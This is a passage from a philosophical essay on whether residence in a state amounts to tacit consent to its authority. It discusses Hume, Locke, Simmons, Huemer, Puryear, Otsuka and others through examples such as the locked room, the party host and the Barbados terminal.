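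Hume uses the foreigner who settles in a new country as evidence against the contract theory. If allegiance came from consent, such settlers ought to be model subjects, but their rulers expect and depend on their allegiance much less than that of natives. A settler's old prince also still claims him. If he fights under his new ruler's commission and his old prince captures him, the law of every country condemns him. Princes spare such prisoners only because they have agreed to, for fear of reprisals. Smith adds, in the lectures at AdamSmithWorks, that English law barred aliens from government office even after naturalisation.

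This is good evidence about whom governments trusted, but weaker evidence about who had a duty to obey. Smith says that states suspect foreigners of a lingering prejudice in favour of their mother country. That suspicion is a prediction that foreigners may fail in their obligations. A bank may charge a stranger a higher interest rate than an old customer, but it doesn't think the stranger has less of a duty to repay.

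Native-born people never get the foreigner's opportunity, and Hume explains why by comparing humans with silkworms and butterflies. If each human generation disappeared before the next arrived, as theirs do, the new one could agree on its own form of government without regard to its ancestors. But people die and are born every hour, so a whole generation can never choose at once, and newcomers have to fit into the existing constitution for government to be stable.

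That makes it impractical to refound the state every thirty years. A government could still ask each person for their consent on their eighteenth birthday, as one version of Dietrich's proposal would allow. The difficulty is that people who said no would still live next door to people who had said yes, and somebody would have to decide whose law applied to disputes between them, such as one over a fence.

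### Why the peasant must still obey

Hume thinks the peasant has a duty to obey his government, and that this duty never depended on the peasant's consent. Someone who has read only the passage about the ship might miss this.

Hume divides moral duties into two kinds. People fulfil some from natural instinct, as when they love their children or pity the unfortunate. They fulfil others only because they see that society could not survive otherwise. Hume puts respect for property, keeping promises and allegiance to government in this second group. By instinct, people want either unlimited freedom or power over others. A little experience teaches them that society needs magistrates, and that magistrates lose their authority if people don't obey them. Hume thinks the duty of allegiance comes from this common interest in preserving society.

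Contract theorists say we must obey because we have promised to, and we should keep our word. Hume thinks the promise is an unnecessary step. On his view, the only good reason to keep our word is that society needs people to do so. Society also needs people to obey magistrates, so the same kind of reason justifies obedience directly.

Hume gives a fuller account in the *Treatise*. When people first set up a government, they would naturally promise to obey it, and for a while their duty to obey rests on that promise. Once the advantages of government are obvious, the duty "takes root of itself". From then on, obeying magistrates serves an interest in public order, while keeping promises serves a separate interest in mutual trust. As evidence, Hume notes that people who expressly promise allegiance regard the promise as an addition to a duty they already had.

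Much of this argument depends on Hume's theory of promises. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise wrongs the person who relied on it, whatever the effect on society, will deny that the duties to keep promises and to obey government have the same foundation. To her, basing the duty to obey on a promise will no longer seem like an unnecessary step.

The ship can also illustrate Hume's own view. If it springs a leak, a passenger who was carried aboard asleep ought to help pump, and to follow the master's directions if someone has to give them, even though he agreed to nothing. Likewise, the peasant's duty depends on whether his society needs its government, and the exit rate doesn't determine that. Even if many people were leaving for higher wages abroad, those who remained could still have a duty to obey.

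Hume argues in *Of the measures of allegiance* that the duty to obey has a limit. People obey for the sake of security and protection, so they are no longer bound when a ruler's oppression makes his authority "perfectly intolerable". He considers the objection that moral rules often still apply after the reasons for them are gone, so that people might still have to obey a tyrant out of habit. He answers that tyranny is common enough that everyone's idea of the rule includes an exception for it, and he adds that no reader of history blames those who took up arms against Nero.

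Hume doesn't want people to use the exception often. In a companion essay, *Of Passive Obedience*, he sides with those who draw the bond of allegiance "very close" and treat resistance as a last refuge when the public is in the greatest danger. He says that rebellion usually brings civil war, and that a people's readiness to rebel is a chief cause of tyranny because it pushes rulers into violence. He thinks it preposterous to spend much effort listing the cases in which resistance is permissible.

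### Whether any effective ruler will do

If people must obey because society needs a government, it seems that any ruler who keeps order, even a usurper, could claim their obedience. *Time, Revolution, and Prescriptive Right in Hume's Theory of Government* (1995) explains that Hume has a separate theory for this problem. The usefulness of government is why people should obey some ruler, and a different set of rules determines which one.

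In *Of the objects of allegiance*, Hume lists five sources of a ruler's title: long possession of power, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law. He does not let subjects choose whichever ruler would serve them best, because they would disagree about who that was, and their disagreement would destroy the peace that government exists to provide. He reasons similarly about property. Society needs stable possession, which it would not have if people could reassign every field to whoever would use it best.

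These rules partly protect the banished prince. Hume says that a person soon gains a right to a horse or a suit of clothes, but that a century is scarcely enough to establish a new government in its subjects' minds. Ten years of quiet would therefore not normally defeat an older title. But where no older title exists, present possession is enough. Hume accepts that the right of the stronger is legitimate in public affairs "when not oppos'd by any other title", and says that the Roman emperors had no better claim for centuries.

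So the objection is partly right. A usurper who exiles the royal family has a rival with a better claim, whereas one who kills them all may not. The theory could therefore give the killer the better title, which is an unattractive result. Hume's account also strengthens the claims of long-established rulers whom Locke would never have accepted. In Locke's example of the Greek Christians under Turkish rule, centuries of possession would count heavily in the Turks' favour, unless their rule became intolerable.

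Hume accepts results of this kind because he thinks the alternative is worse. Few governments could survive a strict inquiry into their origins, and Hume says most titles to land and houses couldn't either, because each has at some time passed through fraud or injustice. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to dispute every ancient conquest, but it does less to show why people should submit to a recent one.

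### A reason owed to each person

Consent theorists also ask why a particular person must obey even a well-founded and useful government, and Dietrich argues that Hume cannot answer them. Showing that someone has an interest in something doesn't establish that he has an obligation. It may be very much in my interest to sign a contract, but I owe nothing until I sign. An anarchist may also deny that she benefits from the state at all, and Hume can't prove her wrong.

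Dietrich also finds a gap in Hume's case against consent. Hume infers from the rarity of consent that "some other foundation of government must also be admitted", but this follows only if most governments have authority. If authority requires consent and hardly anyone has consented, then perhaps hardly any government has authority. Dietrich accepts this conclusion, which Hume would call a paradox that nearly all of mankind rejects.

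The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Amnesty International to illustrate the consent theorist's demand. Even if Amnesty's work is valuable and I have a duty to promote human rights, it cannot require me to pay membership dues unless I join. A defender of Hume can answer that the state is different, because treating my neighbours justly means following the same rules of property and exchange as they do. I can't fulfil that duty by ignoring my own country's property law and sending money to another country.

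That answer explains why a community needs shared rules, but it less clearly explains why every individual must obey them. Hume's reason for obedience is that "society could not otherwise subsist", but society would survive if one peasant quietly poached a rabbit. To condemn the poacher, Hume has to rely on the value of a general rule that makes no exceptions for harmless cases. A consent theorist will ask why a rule that is useful on the whole should bind a peasant who never accepted it.

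Sagar, in *The State Without Sovereignty*, says it is a serious mistake to conclude, as some critics do, that Hume only describes why people feel bound to obey and gives them no reason to. He thinks Hume was trying to change what we expect from a theory of political obligation, and that Hume starts from the opinions of those who obey because he doesn't think philosophy can justify obedience from outside those opinions. This fits the *Treatise*, where Hume says that people's opinions about their moral duties are "in a great measure, infallible". If he is right, showing that people everywhere feel bound to obey goes a long way towards showing that they are.

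But Hume also says there that education and "the artifice of politicians" strengthen people's sense that rebellion is wicked, and that politicians have an obvious interest in teaching this. He thinks the sense of duty would exist without this teaching, since everyone has an interest in order. Still, the peasant's rulers may have strengthened his feeling that he was born to obey, and Hume gives no way to measure by how much.

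## The view that consent needs a clear and fair chance to refuse

Hume objected that his peasant doesn't think staying commits him to anything and can't afford to leave. A. John Simmons built both objections into a general test of when silence or inaction counts as consent in his 1976 article, "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation". His 1979 book, *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives a fuller version.

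Simmons thinks that agreeing to a government's authority can oblige a person to obey it, and that people can agree by keeping quiet. But he thinks hardly anyone has agreed.

### The silent board

In Simmons's example, the board members say nothing about moving their meeting to Tuesday. Their silence gives the chairman the right to reschedule it, which he normally lacks, and gives them a duty to attend at eight o'clock that day.

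On Simmons's account, a person's silence is a sign of consent only if:

1. the situation clearly calls for consent, and she knows this;
2. she has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it;
3. she knows when that period ends;
4. the way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy;
5. objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Simmons imagines a board chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, another who lets members object only by turning a perfect back handspring, and a third who is also the local magistrate and has every objector dismissed and imprisoned. The members' silence doesn't show consent in any of these cases. But minor drawbacks to objecting don't invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous, or because he wants a lift to the station afterwards, has still consented.

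Ordinary residence fails this test at the start. No official asks a woman when she turns eighteen whether she accepts the government, so she isn't answering a question by staying. She also has no set period for objecting. If emigrating is the only way to object, objecting is difficult for most people and disastrous for some. Even a dual citizen who could easily leave for a job in her other country hasn't consented by staying, because nobody asked her.

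The requirement about harmful consequences is the most disputable. Simmons expects some readers to say that a frightened board member does consent, but his consent doesn't bind him. He thinks the choice of description matters little, since the member has no obligation either way. But people who face terrible alternatives sometimes seem to have obligations. Suppose a surgeon tells Hume's wounded man, "I'll operate for my usual fee unless you object." The man says nothing, because without the operation he will die. Most people would think he owes the fee, and it is natural to say he agreed to it.

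Unlike the magistrate, the surgeon didn't create the danger and isn't using it to get an unfair price. Simmons may be able to accept this, since he says that consent must be free of coercion, exploitation and "unfair bargaining advantage" (*Consent*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), and the surgeon is guilty of none of these. But if that is the right way to handle the case, showing that emigration would be a disaster isn't enough to show that staying is not consent. We also need to know whether the state may fairly make people leave if they refuse to consent.

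### Asking residents formally

Simmons thinks that the Laws in Plato's *Crito* have a much better argument than Locke does, because they claim that Athens offered every adult a choice. Dietrich suggests that a modern state could do the same. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that residence would then be consent, as long as people knew what staying meant and had a real alternative. He thought that anyone who calls the choice involuntary because emigration is unpleasant is confusing "convenience with necessity".

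Simmons agrees that a formal procedure could make clear what people are being asked, how to object and by when, and that it could help poor people emigrate. But it could not move the home, family and friends that most people value most. He asks whether a prisoner who has a knife, and could wound himself badly enough to be taken to hospital, is therefore choosing to stay in prison.

His conclusion is more cautious than this comparison suggests. He says that emigration may be a disaster, "if only a small one", and that it may well be bad enough, often enough, to spoil any such procedure. A small disaster isn't obviously an extremely harmful consequence. If a town's only factory told its workers to accept new terms or find jobs elsewhere, some who refused would have to move away from their friends. We would still usually say that the workers who stayed had accepted the terms, though it seems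 important that the factory belongs to the employer.

Simmons rejects a popular argument against a formal choice, which is that living in a state can't be consent because spies and gangsters live in states they are working against. He replies that this confuses consenting with approving. A spy could have consented to the government he is betraying, just as a swindler can make a promise he doesn't intend to keep.

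Simmons also denies that a government has to be just before anyone can consent to it. John Rawls had argued that unjust institutions are a kind of extortion, so consent to them doesn't bind. Simmons answers that a promise to a scoundrel still binds, unless it is a promise to help with his crimes. A person can freely agree to an unjust government's authority if it isn't threatening her, although her duty to fight injustice may outweigh what she then owes it. His five conditions are therefore about how a government asks for consent, and an unjust government could in principle meet them.

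### Acts that bind without being consent

Many people want to stay where they live, and nearly everyone uses the roads and relies on the police. Simmons thinks such behaviour can be related to consent without being consent. It may show that a person would consent if asked. It may make refusing absurd, as it would be for a man who has just lectured his friends that people who won't accept the government are idiots. Or it may give her the same obligations that consenting would have. Someone who joins a baseball game, for example, may have to accept the umpire's decisions even if she never agreed to.

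Simmons thinks Locke's traveller on the highway is like the baseball player. Anyone within a territory gets the protection of its laws, and perhaps it is wrong to take that protection and refuse to obey them. If so, the duty comes from fairness or gratitude, and Locke was mistaken to call it consent.

Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, doubts that gratitude or fairness can explain a duty to obey much better than consent does. Someone who does me a favour I didn't ask for can't name his own reward, but a government claims to decide what its citizens owe it. The fairness argument is weak because most residents receive the state's benefits without a chance to refuse them, so it is hard to accuse them of free-riding. He also points out that people vote knowing that non-voters must obey just as much, which makes it odd to treat voting as the source of the duty.

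Huemer (2013) proposes in *The Problem of Political Authority* that an action communicates agreement only if the person believes she could have avoided the arrangement by not acting. This rule helps explain these cases. Ordering a meal communicates agreement to pay for it, because a customer who orders nothing owes nothing. Using public roads doesn't communicate agreement to pay taxes, because a man who never used them would still have to pay. Residence fits the rule better than voting or using roads, since someone who moves abroad usually escapes most of her old government's demands, and this may be why people who defend the social contract in conversation so often tell their opponents to move.

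### The park and the daydreamer

Simmons defines consent as giving another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, by expressing an intention to give that right. He distinguishes this from promising, whose main purpose is to take on an obligation. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* summarises the reply of Raz, a legal philosopher, who thinks the distinction fails in the political case because to consent to be governed by someone is to promise to obey them. He also thinks people can consent to things other than actions, such as someone's holding a position.

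Raz's other objection matters more for residence. Suppose a notice tells everyone who enters a park that they must keep certain rules. A woman reads it and goes in to enjoy the sunshine. She doesn't enter in order to take on an obligation, but she knows that entering will give her one, and Raz counts this as consent. On his definition, a person consents by doing something she believes will change someone's rights or duties. She must also believe that it will change them because she believes it will, and that people watching will understand this.

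This seems right about the park, and it answers one easy objection to the residence theory, that hardly anyone stays in a country in order to consent. But residents would still have to believe that staying changes what they owe, and Hume gave evidence that most of them don't believe this.

In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward argues that people can consent without realising it. He imagines a board member who daydreams while the chairman announces a Tuesday meeting. When the man later finds out about the meeting, his colleagues tell him that he didn't object and now has to attend. Edward sees nothing odd in this, since the man could have listened. Simmons had called unintentional consent "a patent absurdity", which looks too strong if Edward is right.

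The example gives little support to the residence theory, however. The daydreamer missed a question he was asked, but most residents have never been asked one. Edward also allows that a person might acquire a duty to attend a meeting in this way but not a duty to obey a government. He points out that board members may have agreed, when they joined, that their silence would count as consent whatever they intended. Native-born citizens never joined anything like a board. Similarly, the notice in the park binds visitors only if whoever put it up is in charge of the park.

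### The host and the protection racket

*What social contract?*, a post by the philosopher Nick Shackel on the Practical Ethics blog, explains Huemer's views using the example of a party. The host announces that anyone who stays will have to help tidy up. Guests who hear this and stay have agreed to help.

In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), Huemer compares the state to a gang leader who tells the families on a street that they have agreed to pay him for protection by living in their own houses. They haven't agreed to this, however clearly he explains it. Huemer's objection resembles Brilmayer's about the window washer. Treating staying as consent assumes that the state owns the territory or has some other right to exclude people from it, and a defender of the state can't establish that right without first showing that the state has authority.

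This objection holds even when leaving is easy. Even if the gang leader offered each family a free removal van and a better house across town, a family that stayed would still owe him nothing. So a state could pay everyone's moving costs and find them jobs abroad, and still have no right to treat staying as agreement. Simmons might say that his conditions already cover this, because it isn't reasonable to require people to leave what is theirs in order to object. But then we can't tell whether a way of objecting is reasonable until we know who has a right to what.

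People don't always need authority to ask for consent. If a woman emails her street that she'll arrange a clean-up on Saturday unless anyone objects, her neighbours' silence may well be consent, because they could have objected with a one-line reply. But she would need authority over the street to add that anyone who objected would have to move away.

Huemer, in *Citizenism and open borders*, says that people must be able to opt out of a contract without giving up valuable things that belong to them. A commenter on Shackel's post tries to find counterexamples, starting with a rich host who offers guests an absurdly large sum to stay and clean. The commenter argues that leaving would be unreasonable, but those who stay have surely still agreed. Shackel replies that leaving has to be reasonable apart from the terms on offer. The commenter then says that a guest who leaves gives up the use of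 the host's toilet, and Shackel answers that the guest had no right to it.

Both replies seem correct, and the one about the toilet shows how much Huemer's rule depends on prior rights. If a woman has a right to her house and her place in the town whatever the state decides, making her give them up is like the gang leader's demand. If the state already has a right over the land, she is more like a guest.

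Locke's argument about the founders' land is meant to give the state such a right. The right would come from the founders' consent, not that of the people living there now, so the argument isn't circular. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons says that our forebears could not have had authority to consent for us. A Lockean can agree and say that the founders bound only the land.

But this argument works only if the original owners really did put their land under the government. If 97 of the 100 farmers in a valley put their farms under a common government and three refuse, then on Locke's reasoning the government has no right over those three farms, and a family living on one of them a century later owes it nothing for doing so. States claim all the land within their borders, but few could show that the original owners freely submitted any of it. States that began in conquest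 can't use the argument at all, as Locke would agree.

It is also unclear how much the founding farmers would have handed over. If they only asked their government to settle disputes and catch thieves, it is less like the host of a party than like a security firm, which can't evict its clients. Locke's argument works only if the farmers made submission to the government a condition of keeping the land. But if they did, that brings back Mack's objection that the state's right over the land makes residents' consent unnecessary.

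### Nowhere without a state

Simmons mentions, as a further reason to doubt that residence is voluntary, that people have nowhere to go outside every state. This is true even of a rich person who speaks six languages. Huemer, quoted in Practical Ethics, lists the remaining options as living in the ocean, moving to Antarctica or committing suicide. Locke's dissatisfied subject could at least look for an empty place to begin a new commonwealth.

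If the board members reject Tuesday, they keep their usual Thursday meeting. But someone who rejects her government by emigrating comes under another government, which can say that she consents to it by living there. A commenter on Shackel's post compares this to a business world in which anyone who leaves a contract with one company thereby enters a contract with another, and suspects that agreements in such a world would lack their usual moral force.

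That may go too far. Most people have to work for somebody, but we don't usually think this frees them from their contracts with the employers they choose. Likewise, a woman who compares Spain with Portugal and moves to Portugal may well have agreed to obey Portuguese law. But she hasn't agreed to live under a state in the first place, because she had no way to refuse that. Locke needs her to have agreed to it, since he starts from the claim that people are naturally free of any government. So even if moving were easy, a low exit rate would show at most that people preferred their own government to the others available.

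*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* reconstructs the 1976 argument as relying on the premise that an adequate theory must explain why most citizens normally have political obligations. On that premise, consent theory fails because too few people have consented. A consent theorist could reject the premise, as Dietrich does, and accept that most people have no such obligations. Simmons leaves room for this in his later essay, saying that philosophical anarchism may turn out to be the most defensible position. On the version he favours, no existing state has full authority, though an ideally free and just one might. On this view, people should decide case by case whether to obey rather than presume that they ought to, and it would often be wrong to undermine a decent state.

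### Counting dissent instead of departures

In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends a version of tacit consent that does not depend on residence. He defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and argues that it can be a key part of a theory of legitimacy.

This avoids several of the problems with residence. If people can object by marching or signing a petition, they don't have to give up their homes to do it. The state would not need a special right over the land, for the same reason that the woman with the email needs no authority over her street. It would also matter less that every other place has a government, since people could object where they live.

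Silence may still not meet Simmons's conditions for consent. Someone who has never protested may not know that anyone is counting her silence as consent. There is also no deadline for objecting, although Cíbik could say that people may object at any time and that their silence counts only until they do. Whether objecting is safe depends on the country. The subjects of Hume's usurper didn't complain, but their silence was no evidence of consent. Simmons calls non-resistance a "particularly feeble" sign of consent, partly because most people can't resist a state. But signing a petition is much easier than resisting, at least where the police leave petitioners alone, so his argument doesn't settle whether silence shows consent in free countries.

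The harder problem is that people who object to a government remain subject to it. Some countries treat every adult as an organ donor unless she registers a refusal. If the government publicises the rule and the form takes five minutes, a woman who knows about it and does nothing has arguably consented, but only because sending in the form would have let her keep her organs. If she sent in a similar form refusing the government's authority, she would still get a tax bill. Huemer holds that an explicit refusal must override any supposed implicit consent, and states don't recognise such refusals. Her neighbours' silence is then also weak evidence of agreement, since they would live under the same laws whatever they said.

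Cíbik could answer that his theory is about whether a system of rule is legitimate, so it needn't show that each citizen has bound herself to obey. Where protest is safe and sometimes changes things, a lack of it may be good evidence that most people find the system acceptable. That is plausible, but finding a system acceptable is closer to what Simmons calls approval than to an act of consent. This answer would also make the exit rate largely irrelevant, since people may protest without leaving, or leave only for higher wages.

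## The view that people who want to stay are staying freely

Simmons's criticisms persuaded most political philosophers to give up the residence theory. Puryear thinks they gave it up too quickly. He argues that most adults in liberal democracies have consented to their state's lawful actions by staying, even if they have never thought about it and could not leave.

Critics usually say that consent must be intentional, informed and voluntary, and that staying in a country is typically none of these. Puryear denies that consent has to be intentional. He accepts the other two requirements but thinks they are easier to meet than the critics suppose.

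### The terminal and the party

On a visit to Barbados, Puryear came to a port terminal with a sign outside that read "ENTERING THIS FACILITY IS DEEMED VALID CONSENT TO SCREENING OR INSPECTION." He understood the sign and walked in, though he only wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown. If a guard had asked to look in his bag, he could hardly have refused on the ground that he had never intended to consent. The example resembles Raz's notice in the park and is just as convincing.

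By 2010 Simmons had revised his requirement so that a person need only intend to communicate consent. This covers people who lie. Suppose the police at a crime scene ask a man whether they may search his home, and he says yes to avoid suspicion but plans to turn them away at the door. He has consented, although he only meant to pretend. Puryear replies that he wasn't trying to communicate anything to the guards in Barbados either. He knew that walking in would signal consent, but people don't aim at everything they know they will cause. A woman who drives to work knows she is wearing down her tyres, but that isn't why she drives.

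Some residents never decide to stay. Puryear argues that they can still consent, adapting an example from Huemer. A party host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to let him charge their credit card towards the cleaning. One guest hears this and means to leave in time, but gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge her. In his view, someone who consents by doing something must mean to do it, so a man whom a crowd pushed into the terminal would not have consented. But someone who consents by doing nothing need not mean to do nothing, and Puryear counts remaining in a country as doing nothing.

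It seems fair that the guest should pay, though perhaps because she ignored a fair warning rather than because she agreed. She heard the announcement from the person whose house it was, whereas most residents have heard no announcement. As Huemer's gang leader example shows, it also isn't obvious that a state is entitled to make one.

### What residents should have known

Puryear doesn't dispute that most people may not know they consent by staying, but he thinks it is enough that they should have known. Simmons accepts something similar about a man who orders a meal without realising he will have to pay. The man has committed himself to paying if he ought to have known how restaurants work, but he owes nothing if his ignorance is excusable.

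The philosopher Harry Beran had used this idea to defend the residence theory in 1977. According to Puryear, Beran claimed that adults in countries with universal education know three things:

1. anyone who remains in a state's territory on coming of age accepts full membership of the state;
2. anyone who accepts membership of an association with rules, without coercion or deception, takes on an obligation to obey them;
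3. a state is an association of this kind.

It follows that people who stay take on an obligation to obey. Beran thought people who had never drawn this conclusion might be negligent, because new adults ought to consider what their new status involves. Simmons called this charge "ridiculous", since ordinary people don't behave as if they had joined anything when they came of age.

Puryear agrees with Simmons that people may not know the first claim, but he thinks they could easily work it out. Educated adults understand that when they visit another country, they submit to its government's authority and can't escape its laws by pointing out that they are visitors. Puryear says it would be irrational to think that willingly entering a country is consent but willingly remaining is not.

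But travellers may know only that the local police will apply the law to them. A man whom smugglers had drugged and carried across the border would also expect the speed limits to apply to him, but he wouldn't think he had consented to them. Hume's peasants could likewise believe that visitors are subject to the king because they are in his country, and natives because they were born there, without thinking that either group had consented.

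The appeal to negligence also seems to assume what it is meant to help prove. A person can be at fault for not knowing something only if it is true. The diner should have known that ordering food commits him to paying, because restaurants already work that way. In Barbados, the sign had already given a special meaning to walking in. Puryear and his critics disagree about whether staying in a country has any such meaning. If it has none, the residents who never thought of staying as consent haven't overlooked anything.

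### The locked room

A government could deal with ignorance by telling everyone that it will treat staying as consent, as Dietrich suggested, but Hume's passenger would still be unable to get off his ship.

Puryear finds an answer in "Of Power", a chapter of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he has been longing to see. The man wakes up, is glad of the company and prefers to stay. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily.

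Simmons agrees that a person can freely choose to spend the evening at home even if, unknown to her, somebody has blocked the exits. He objects to consent that people give *only because* they have no other option. Puryear accepts that such consent doesn't bind, but replies that when people want to stay, being unable to leave is not the only reason they stay. If most residents of a country want to be there, most of them are staying voluntarily, however hard it is to leave.

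Locke did not think the man in the locked room was free. He defines liberty as the power to do something or not, whichever one prefers, and says the man "is not at liberty not to stay". Similarly, a paralysed man who would rather sit still sits voluntarily but not freely. Puryear treats "free" and "voluntary" as equivalent here but notes that Locke does not. The difference may matter for Locke's politics. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he wanted conquered peoples to be in a "full state of liberty" to choose their government, and someone behind a locked door does not have liberty as the *Essay* defines it.

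This view draws on an old dispute about whether a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. The main reason to think so is that an act doesn't seem to be up to me if I couldn't have done anything else. Philosophers who disagree often use a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In Puryear's version, a man is in a room with an unlocked door, and someone is standing by to lock it if he tries to leave. He never tries. He could not have left, but the person standing by did nothing, so it is hard to see how that person made his choice to stay less free.

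Puryear says that most philosophers think people can act freely without being able to do otherwise. He offers his defence to everyone except "committed incompatibilists", who hold that nobody acts freely if earlier causes determine everything people do. Many incompatibilists hold this because they think freedom requires the ability to do otherwise.

This makes the defence look more widely acceptable than it is. A philosopher can think that freedom is compatible with determinism and still think that locked doors threaten it. Locke's definition of liberty requires only that the man would succeed in leaving if he preferred to leave. Many people could meet that condition even if earlier causes had determined their preferences, but the man in the room fails it because the door is locked.

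Frankfurt's examples were also about moral responsibility, which is different from consent. Suppose the man in the room had promised to be home for dinner but talks happily until midnight without trying the door. His wife can reasonably blame him, because the lock had nothing to do with his staying. It doesn't follow that he has agreed to whatever the owner of the house demands from people who stay. Consent changes what others may do to a person, and it normally matters that they could have prevented the change by refusing.

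*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) explains and amends the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's distinction between freedom and voluntariness. In one example, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she would die on the journey. Olsaretti says that Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily, because she stays only because she has no acceptable alternative. In another example, Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a fence that she can't get through. Olsaretti says that Wendy stays voluntarily, even though she is not free to leave.

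On Colburn's account, whether someone acts voluntarily depends partly on what she believes. A bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks a robber will shoot her acts non-voluntarily, even if his gun is empty. Similarly, a resident who stays only because she wrongly believes that guards shoot people at the border is not staying voluntarily, even if the border is open. Colburn also says that a person acts voluntarily if she has a second reason that would be enough on its own. If Daisy's only way out of her city were a dangerous journey across a desert, but she loved the city and would stay even if there were a motorway, she would be staying voluntarily.

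These distinctions support Puryear's point that staying doesn't become involuntary just because leaving is very hard. They also show that the exit rate is nearly useless as evidence of whether people stay voluntarily. The rate is zero in both Daisy's city and Wendy's, so to tell which woman is staying voluntarily, we have to know why each of them stays.

### The tree and the flood

A person who merely prefers staying to the only alternative, as Hume's passenger prefers the ship to the sea, is not staying willingly. Puryear takes a stricter test from a 2003 book by the political philosopher Michael Otsuka, under which people stay voluntarily if they find being in a place "positively attractive in absolute terms", as the man in the locked room does. Someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood chooses the tree only because the water is worse, so she acts under duress.

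Puryear says that most Americans are like the man in the room. He guesses, without citing a survey, that "probably less than ten percent" of people in the United States want to leave but cannot. According to Gallup's *Record Numbers of Younger Women Want to Leave the U.S* (2025), about one in five Americans said in both 2024 and 2025 that they would like to move abroad permanently if they could. Among women aged 15 to 44 the figure was 40 per cent in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2014.

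This doesn't refute the guess, because Gallup asks what people would "ideally" like if they had the opportunity. Some people who say they would like to move could do so now, so they don't stay merely because they have to. The true figure could easily be above ten per cent, though. Even if it were one in five, a large majority would still want to stay, and Puryear claims only that the state has authority over most residents. But one in five American adults is more than 50 million people.

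The rise among younger women also reveals an odd consequence of the theory. Puryear says that if the man in the room changed his mind and decided to leave, his stay would stop being voluntary. So if a woman was happy in Ohio in 2014 and is now desperate to leave but can't, the state has lost whatever authority over her it got from her residence. Nothing visible about her residence has changed, and the state may not know it has lost that authority.

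Puryear also uses two tests of wanting to stay, which can give different answers. The man in the room would stay even with the door open, which suggests that he rates being inside at least as highly as being outside (*V* ≥ *W* in the earlier notation). The test about the tree concerns only whether *V* is high enough to be attractive in itself. A woman might find Ohio attractive in itself but love Lisbon more, and be unable to get a Portuguese visa. She would pass the second test but not the first, because she would leave if she could. Puryear doesn't say which test decides her case.

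He also counts people who stay from "just inertia" among those who genuinely want to be where they are. Locke offers some support for this, since he says the only motive for continuing as we are is "the present satisfaction in it". But he adds that a man can admit that plenty is better than poverty and still do nothing, as long as poverty doesn't make him uneasy. On that account, people who stay from inertia may not be suffering much, but they needn't think they are better off where they are.

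### Beran, Boxill and Otsuka on existing states

Puryear goes further than most other defenders of actual consent. Beran and another philosopher, Bernard Boxill, think existing states must reform before they can claim authority from their residents' consent.

Beran's reforms would give people three ways to refuse consent. Anyone could leave, a minority concentrated in one area could secede, and other dissenters could move to a territory set aside for them. He argued that a promise can be binding even when the choice was hard. For example, a man with a fatal illness who promises to follow a hospital's rules is bound by that promise, even if he dislikes the rules and would die if the hospital didn't admit him.

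George Klosko replies in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* that the hospital did not make the man ill. If its agent had infected him with a virus that only that hospital could cure, and the hospital had then made him sign over half his income for life, he would owe nothing. Klosko thinks a state that orders people to consent or leave is more like this second hospital, because it creates the hard choice to get their agreement. He allows that a state might fairly withhold its own benefits from people who refuse, but exile also takes away their friends and neighbours, whom the state did not provide. He adds that few people could use the right to secede, and that the dissenters' territory has all the disadvantages of exile and a stigma as well.

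Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, tries to make it easier to refuse consent. Everyone would have a right to a share of land and other resources that gave them the same opportunity for welfare as anyone else. Anyone who rejected every government could declare her plot an independent state with one citizen. She would then have land to live on if she refused consent, instead of having to leap into the ocean like the passenger in Hume's example.

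Otsuka admits that many people would find life alone on a plot much worse than life in society, however much land they had. He wants these people to have a wide range of political societies to choose from, from rural to urban and with different cultures, and enough resources to flourish in several and move easily between them. He thinks that if people stay in one society under those conditions, we can infer that they stay because it suits them and not "out of resignation".

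Otsuka's conditions would make a low exit rate much better evidence that people want to stay, because those who didn't would have somewhere good to go. No existing state meets those conditions. In *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, a discussion of Otsuka's book, Bertram (2003) wondered whether it followed that no actual state has legitimate authority. Otsuka replied that actual states "systematically violate" people's right not to be ruled without their consent. He compared this right to the right not to have a kidney removed without consent, which only extreme circumstances could override, though he thought the right against being ruled was less stringent. He didn't conclude that everyone should suddenly stop obeying the law, because the resulting anarchy would be worse.

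### What the man in the room has agreed to

Even if the man in the locked room is staying voluntarily, he hasn't agreed to anything and is only enjoying a conversation. Puryear grants part of this objection in a note, where he says he is claiming only that most residents willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. He can say this because, on his view, a voluntary act is consent if the person knows, or should know, that it counts as consent. For example, Puryear didn't want the guards in Barbados to search him, but he consented to the search by walking in.

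To defend the claim that people consent by staying in a country they can't leave, Puryear has to combine the terminal and the locked room into one example, a room with both a sign and a locked door. The terminal had a sign, but it was possible to turn back, and the locked room has no sign.

Suppose the man wakes up to find a notice saying that anyone who remains in the room agrees to pay its owner £200. He is still glad of the company, and he would stay with the door open if the room were free. But he may think the evening is worth only £20. In that case he would suggest going somewhere else if the door were open, and he stays only because it is locked. It would be absurd for the owner to claim £200 just because the man was happy to be there.

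Puryear holds that nobody is exploiting the man if he would have come to the room by choice and stayed with the door unlocked. That may be right when nobody wants anything from him. But if the owner demands something in return, we also have to ask whether the man would have stayed on those terms.

A woman may want to stay in her country to live near her brothers, in the town where she grew up, and still detest the government. She can't live there without being subject to the government's laws, so her wish to stay is little evidence that she would accept those laws if she could refuse them. If she stayed after the government doubled her taxes, it may be because she loved the town more than she hated the taxes.

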